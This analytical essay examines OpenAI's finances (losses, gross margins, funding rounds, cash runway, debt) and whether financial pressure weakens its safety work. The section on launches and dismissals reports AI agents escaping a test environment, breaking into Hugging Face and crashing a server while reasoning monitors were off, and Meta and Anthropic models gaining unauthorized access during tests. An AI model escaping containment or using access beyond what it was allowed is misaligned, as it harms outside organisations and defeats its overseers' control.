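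The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. In a later letter, OpenAI said the commitment was to AI safety and denied having promised the computing to Superalignment. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing later grew tenfold, the full amount would be only 2% of the new total.

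Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that the pledge was a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power. A chip running safety experiments can't also serve customers or train the next product, so financial pressure could plausibly reduce the computing power available for safety work. Yet Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, which is a claim about its beliefs rather than its finances.

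Given the timing, internal politics may explain the refusals at least as well as losses do. OpenAI was still burning little cash in the first half of 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman soon returned. The team had then lost the only person with enough influence to get it more computing power. Another source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start.

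### Launches, a resignation and three dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain shows that the company had several warnings. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's tools for monitoring its models' reasoning weren't running on those tests. Not For Private Gain takes the incident as a sign that the company may be breaching the rule on safety decisions.

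These choices could reflect haste or staff misjudging the danger, and nothing in the account ties them to investors or revenue. OpenAI later accepted costly delays. In August it paused part of the training and testing of its next model, Astra. Around the start of October it shelved an Astra launch after the model failed OpenAI's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). By then the hack was public and regulators were investigating, so the delays are weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs speed against safety without outside scrutiny.

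David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned at about the same time and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". Robinson argued that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's account supports the claim about haste, but Robinson traced the problem to OpenAI's habit of trial and error, which a profitable company could share.

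Days earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. This case comes closest to an accusation about money, because Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak gave a narrower explanation, saying that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

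The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good security reasons to protect. But the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Nolan also quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who said that California law protects whistleblowers who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outside groups. That makes the dismissals easier to defend in court but doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive. Even if Balesni's account is right, "near-term interests" could mean reputation or secrecy as easily as revenue.

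### Could something else explain it?

Competition is the most serious alternative explanation for any pressure on safety work, because a company losing customers to rivals has a reason to hurry whether or not it loses money. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) describes pressure on OpenAI from SpaceX, Meta and cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by late August, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), though the two companies count some sales differently.

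Meta's advertising business makes large profits, yet one of its models also gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during testing, as did Anthropic's models. This kind of failure can therefore happen at a company without OpenAI's losses. However, Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious and attributes Meta's and Anthropic's to setup errors involving an outside supplier. The comparison with Meta weakens the argument that losses put pressure on safety work, but losses could still make competition more dangerous. A profitable company can fall behind for a year and still pay its own bills, whereas OpenAI would have to explain the delay to the investors it needed next.

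Revenue also pays for safety work. Taylor argued that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more its nonprofit foundation can spend, and announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which includes reducing AI's risks. But in March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI, which was then worth nearly $200 billion. Taylor also testified that the company, rather than the foundation, does the safety research, so OpenAI's safety teams still depend on the company's budget.

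Business customers may push OpenAI toward safety too. By November 2026 most of its revenue came from enterprise sales, and businesses that give an AI agent access to their files will pay for predictable behavior. But customers pay mainly to reduce their own risks, not risks to others. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from OpenAI's internal testing and harmed an outside company. An August 2026 Fortune headline put the cost to OpenAI in the "millions", which is tiny compared with a quarterly operating loss of more than $10 billion, although lost trust could eventually cost far more.

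A shortage of money might make OpenAI safer. Gizmodo wrote that if we take seriously the recent reports of AI models hacking companies, OpenAI's slowdown "probably isn't a bad thing for humanity". Losses could lead OpenAI to rush while investors are still willing to fund it, and then force it to train less once they refuse.

Spending figures could help test these explanations, but neither The Information's 2024 breakdown nor the audited accounts separate safety from other research. The financial reporting can therefore show how much money OpenAI needs, but not how that need affects its safety work. Even if safety spending were listed separately, it would need a careful definition, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

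Kahn's reporting on refused computing requests and Kolter's testimony about delayed releases are more informative on this point than any figure for losses. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish how much money and how many staff support its safety committee. Those figures would cover oversight of the company, but not how much computing or how many researchers it assigns to safety.

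## Can OpenAI, and the AI race, keep being paid for?

OpenAI could run out of money without AI development slowing down. Google and Meta have profitable businesses that pay for their research, and if OpenAI shrank, its staff and the servers it rents could go to a competitor. Ed Zitron, the journalist who published OpenAI's audited accounts, doubts that either OpenAI or the wider AI race can stay funded. In *Credit Crunch* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are very unlikely to find all the loans they need, and that the damage from falling short would spread through the tech industry.

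### A record quarter and a slow funding round

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from $6.7 billion in the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal put the operating loss at $10.9 billion. The Financial Times put it at about $13.5 billion including stock compensation, which the Journal's "adjusted" figure presumably excludes.

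By the Journal's figures, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. But its total loss still grew, because costs rose by about $4.1 billion between the two quarters while revenue rose by only $3.3 billion.

In March, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said this gave the company "a lot of flexibility" (The Irish Times, *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts*, 2026). By September it was seeking another $30 billion, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that demand fell short, so OpenAI cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. One financial adviser said no wealthy client had shown interest.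 OpenAI secured about $11 billion and gave investors more time to supply the rest.

OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly, Dina reports.

The slow round may reflect the price as well as investors' willingness to invest. Even the reduced valuation was nearly 50% higher than in March, and some of the investors who refused it might have accepted a lower one. The timing was also poor, because OpenAI's first deadline fell on a day when AI-linked stocks dropped sharply, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

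### Does OpenAI lose money on its customers?

The best argument for confidence is OpenAI's revenue growth. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, and OpenAI expects $35 billion in 2026. The 2026 forecast looks safe because OpenAI would almost reach it even if sales stopped growing after September.

Growth helps only if customers pay more than it costs to serve them. Zitron argued for years that they didn't, and in November 2025 he estimated that OpenAI's inference costs alone were two or three times its revenue. DSHR's Blog (2026) makes a related argument about subscriptions, citing an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that found a subscriber who uses just a quarter of their allowance costs more to serve than they pay. That may be true of heavy users, but it doesn't show whether the average customer is unprofitable.

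The audited accounts do. In 2025 the direct cost of serving customers was $7.5 billion, which gives this gross margin:

($13.07 billion − $7.5 billion) ÷ $13.07 billion ≈ 43%

The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* that Zitron's own scoop had refuted his main argument. A company that loses money on each sale goes bankrupt sooner if it grows faster, but one that makes money on each sale can eventually cover even very large fixed costs if it grows enough. Lovely adds that OpenAI might not get that far.

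The Information had reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, short of the 46% OpenAI had forecast. The audited margin rose over the same period, from 28% to 43%. OpenAI has not published a reconciliation of the two measures.

The most likely explanation is that they account for free ChatGPT users differently. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, calculate that a 33% margin implies spending about $8.8 billion on running models for all users. They cite The Information's figure of around $4.5 billion for paying users alone, and suspect that OpenAI had begun to count the computing for free users as marketing. PitchBook (2026) also treats the 33% figure as including the cost of free users.

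A rough sum supports this explanation, though it is unconfirmed. Microsoft was reportedly entitled to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2.6 billion, which would normally count as a direct cost. Adding the $4.5 billion for paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the audited $7.5 billion. However, OpenAI recorded only $527 million of its payments to Microsoft as sales and marketing. For the explanation to hold, either other cloud companies ran most of the free service or OpenAI recorded some of its cost under research.

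A third margin includes only the cost of running models for paying users. It was about 70% in October 2025, up from 52% at the end of 2024, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*. All three margins are positive, so the claim that OpenAI loses money serving customers was wrong for 2025.

### Could OpenAI cut its research?

Most of OpenAI's costs are for research, which it could in principle reduce. Even with no research spending, it would have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in 2025, because spending on sales, marketing and administration exceeded its gross profit. That loss would have been 13% of revenue, down from 26% in 2024, so the business excluding research was approaching break-even.

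Sevilla and colleagues reached a similar result for the four months in which GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and inference, staff, marketing and administration cost nearly as much. Gross profit was about $2 billion, but OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. If models go out of date that quickly, developing them is closer to a recurring expense than a one-time investment.

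According to Lovely, Zitron has since argued that training costs should count toward the gross margin. Lovely objects that this is a different argument. That's true, but it's also a better one, because if OpenAI has to keep training new models to retain its customers, training is a regular cost of having them.

Contracts also limit how fast OpenAI can cut spending. The credit rating agency S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracted future sales, according to 鲍's *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*. If OpenAI used fewer chips for research, it could still owe rent on the unused ones unless it found customers or another tenant for them.

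### How long would the money last?

A rough estimate of OpenAI's cash at the end of 2027 is its cash at the end of 2025, plus the funding received in 2026, minus the forecast cash burn of $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027.

Reports differ on OpenAI's starting cash. Zitron found just over $50 billion in assets on the audited balance sheet, almost half of it in cash, which Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* takes to be about $25 billion. The Decoder, citing The Information, gives roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. The audited figure is the better one for cash. The larger figure may include short-term investments that OpenAI could sell quickly, since it would still fit within the total assets. The calculation below uses $25 billion; starting from $40 billion would add $15 billion to every result.

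The funding is harder to pin down. EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the $122 billion from March as commitments, which investors may pay in stages. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised about $110 billion of it between them, according to Fast Company Middle East, so a delay by one of them would matter a great deal. There is no public total for the cash that had arrived by December. If all of it had, along with the $11 billion from the autumn round, OpenAI would end 2027 with $73 billion:

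$25 billion + $122 billion + $11 billion − $45 billion − $40 billion = $73 billion

If OpenAI received only half of the $122 billion from March, it would have $12 billion left at the end of 2027. It would run out before then only if it received less than $49 billion.

All of this assumes that OpenAI's revenue triples to $105 billion in 2027. The next table shows what happens if it doesn't and OpenAI spends as planned anyway.

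| Revenue in 2027, in billions of dollars | Cash burn in 2027 | Left at end of 2027, all March money received | Left at end of 2027, half received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (forecast) | 40 | 73 | 12 |
| 70 (double 2026) | 75 | 38 | −23 |
| 50 (no growth since September) | 95 | 18 | −43 |

The lower rows are pessimistic because they don't account for the savings on computing if OpenAI had fewer customers. If direct costs fell by 57 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, in line with the audited 2025 margin, revenue of $70 billion would mean cash burn of about $55 billion rather than $75 billion. OpenAI would then have $58 billion left with all of the March money, or be $3 billion short with half of it.

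OpenAI could triple its revenue as forecast even if its growth slowed. If annualized revenue reaches $70 billion by the end of 2026, as OpenAI expects, it will have more than tripled in a year. It would then have to only roughly double, growing steadily to about $150 billion by the end of 2027, to produce $105 billion over that year. But OpenAI also has to replace the customers it loses, and PitchBook estimates that 41% of subscribers leave within a year.

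OpenAI can probably pay its bills through 2027, but it can't carry out its plans without raising another very large sum. In February, it expected to burn $85 billion in 2028 and $51 billion in 2029, and no newer yearly forecasts for those years are public. Even with all its funding and $105 billion of revenue in 2027, it would be $63 billion short by the end of 2029. The July presentation shows negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, which implies a gap of about $120 billion.

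### Anthropic and the lenders

Investors have supplied a sum of that size to Anthropic, whose listing in November 2026 raised more than $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Bankers and investors had first expected a valuation of $2 trillion. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar on the comparable measure, which includes stock compensation.

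OpenAI and Anthropic count cloud sales differently, which inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's but barely affects their losses. A year earlier, the two had been burning cash at similar rates relative to revenue, according to Fortune (2025). A company can evidently build leading AI models without heavy losses.

Anthropic faces risks too. Its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It has commitments of $900.9 billion through 2045, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion, less than the amount due. Many of its computing contracts require minimum payments even if it uses less, according to 凤凰网's *在座各位AI，都是“垃圾* (2026). Still,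 Anthropic had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing, so a bad year wouldn't ruin it.

Both companies also want to borrow. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) describes their bankers pressing for investment-grade ratings, which would let cautious lenders such as insurers buy their bonds. OpenAI has no rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and fund managers expected Anthropic's rating to be below investment grade, or "junk". Zitron thinks the labs will need at least $50 billion in new debt every year, when even the US government pays more than 5.3% to borrow for ten years.

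In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) came to a more hopeful conclusion after tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Lenders put up much of it when Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $9 billion. The largest deal pays for Google's AI chips and works like this:

1. Investors commit $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal, and pay it out in stages as the chips arrive.
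2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit of $29 billion.

Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centers, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant stops paying rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing for leading AI models.

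The deal also gives an idea of how much a weak credit rating adds to borrowing costs. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the debt it didn't back. On $50 billion, that difference comes to about $1.4 billion a year. OpenAI could afford this on top of burning $40 billion in cash, although the cost would grow with each year's borrowing. So Zitron's argument is stronger as a warning that lenders might refuse to lend than as a complaint about interest rates.

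Whether they would refuse depends heavily on the suppliers. Broadcom's promise backed all but $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion that investors lent, so most of the deal shows confidence in Broadcom at least as much as in Anthropic. Large technology companies have less money to spare than they did. In the first three quarters of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, more than their operations brought in, 凤凰网 reports. S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade in the summer and lowered its outlook for Meta's rating in October.

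Epoch AI's conclusion was about the near term, and it has held up for Anthropic. It's less reassuring about OpenAI, whose slow funding round came after the analysis. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with both companies.

### Would a crash slow AI development or move it?

Some people who worry about AI risk might welcome a financial crash, since a company that can't pay for computing can't train more dangerous models. Lovely warns that "we can't count on the bursting of a bubble to save us", and thinks people who want to stop AI companies will have to do it deliberately.

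If OpenAI failed alone, Lovely would probably be right. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google and Meta together owned about a third, though they used much of it to serve cloud customers or choose what to show people on their apps. Microsoft, Oracle and the other companies that rent servers to OpenAI would still have those servers and would want new customers. Elon Musk's xAI has already found a customer for some of its capacity, agreeing to rent Anthropic an entire data center and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year.

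A crash across the whole sector would slow the AI race more. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the leading companies will no longer be able to increase their share of that supply. Keeping up the same growth after that would require spending on AI chips and data centers, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually. Lenders who had just lost money on AI would be unlikely to fund that.

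Even then, development would slow rather than stop. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and the chips would improve. Companies could also keep training new models with the computing power they already had. Google and Meta could pay for more of this from their own profits than OpenAI could, so their share of the most advanced work would probably rise. With fewer competitors, they might have less reason to hurry, but control of the technology would also be more concentrated.

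A government might rescue OpenAI rather than let it fail. Lovely notes that OpenAI signed computing deals worth around $1.4 trillion with some of the world's largest companies, so its collapse could cause a wider economic crisis, and that these deals give it unusual influence over lawmakers. A rescue would use public money to keep development going.
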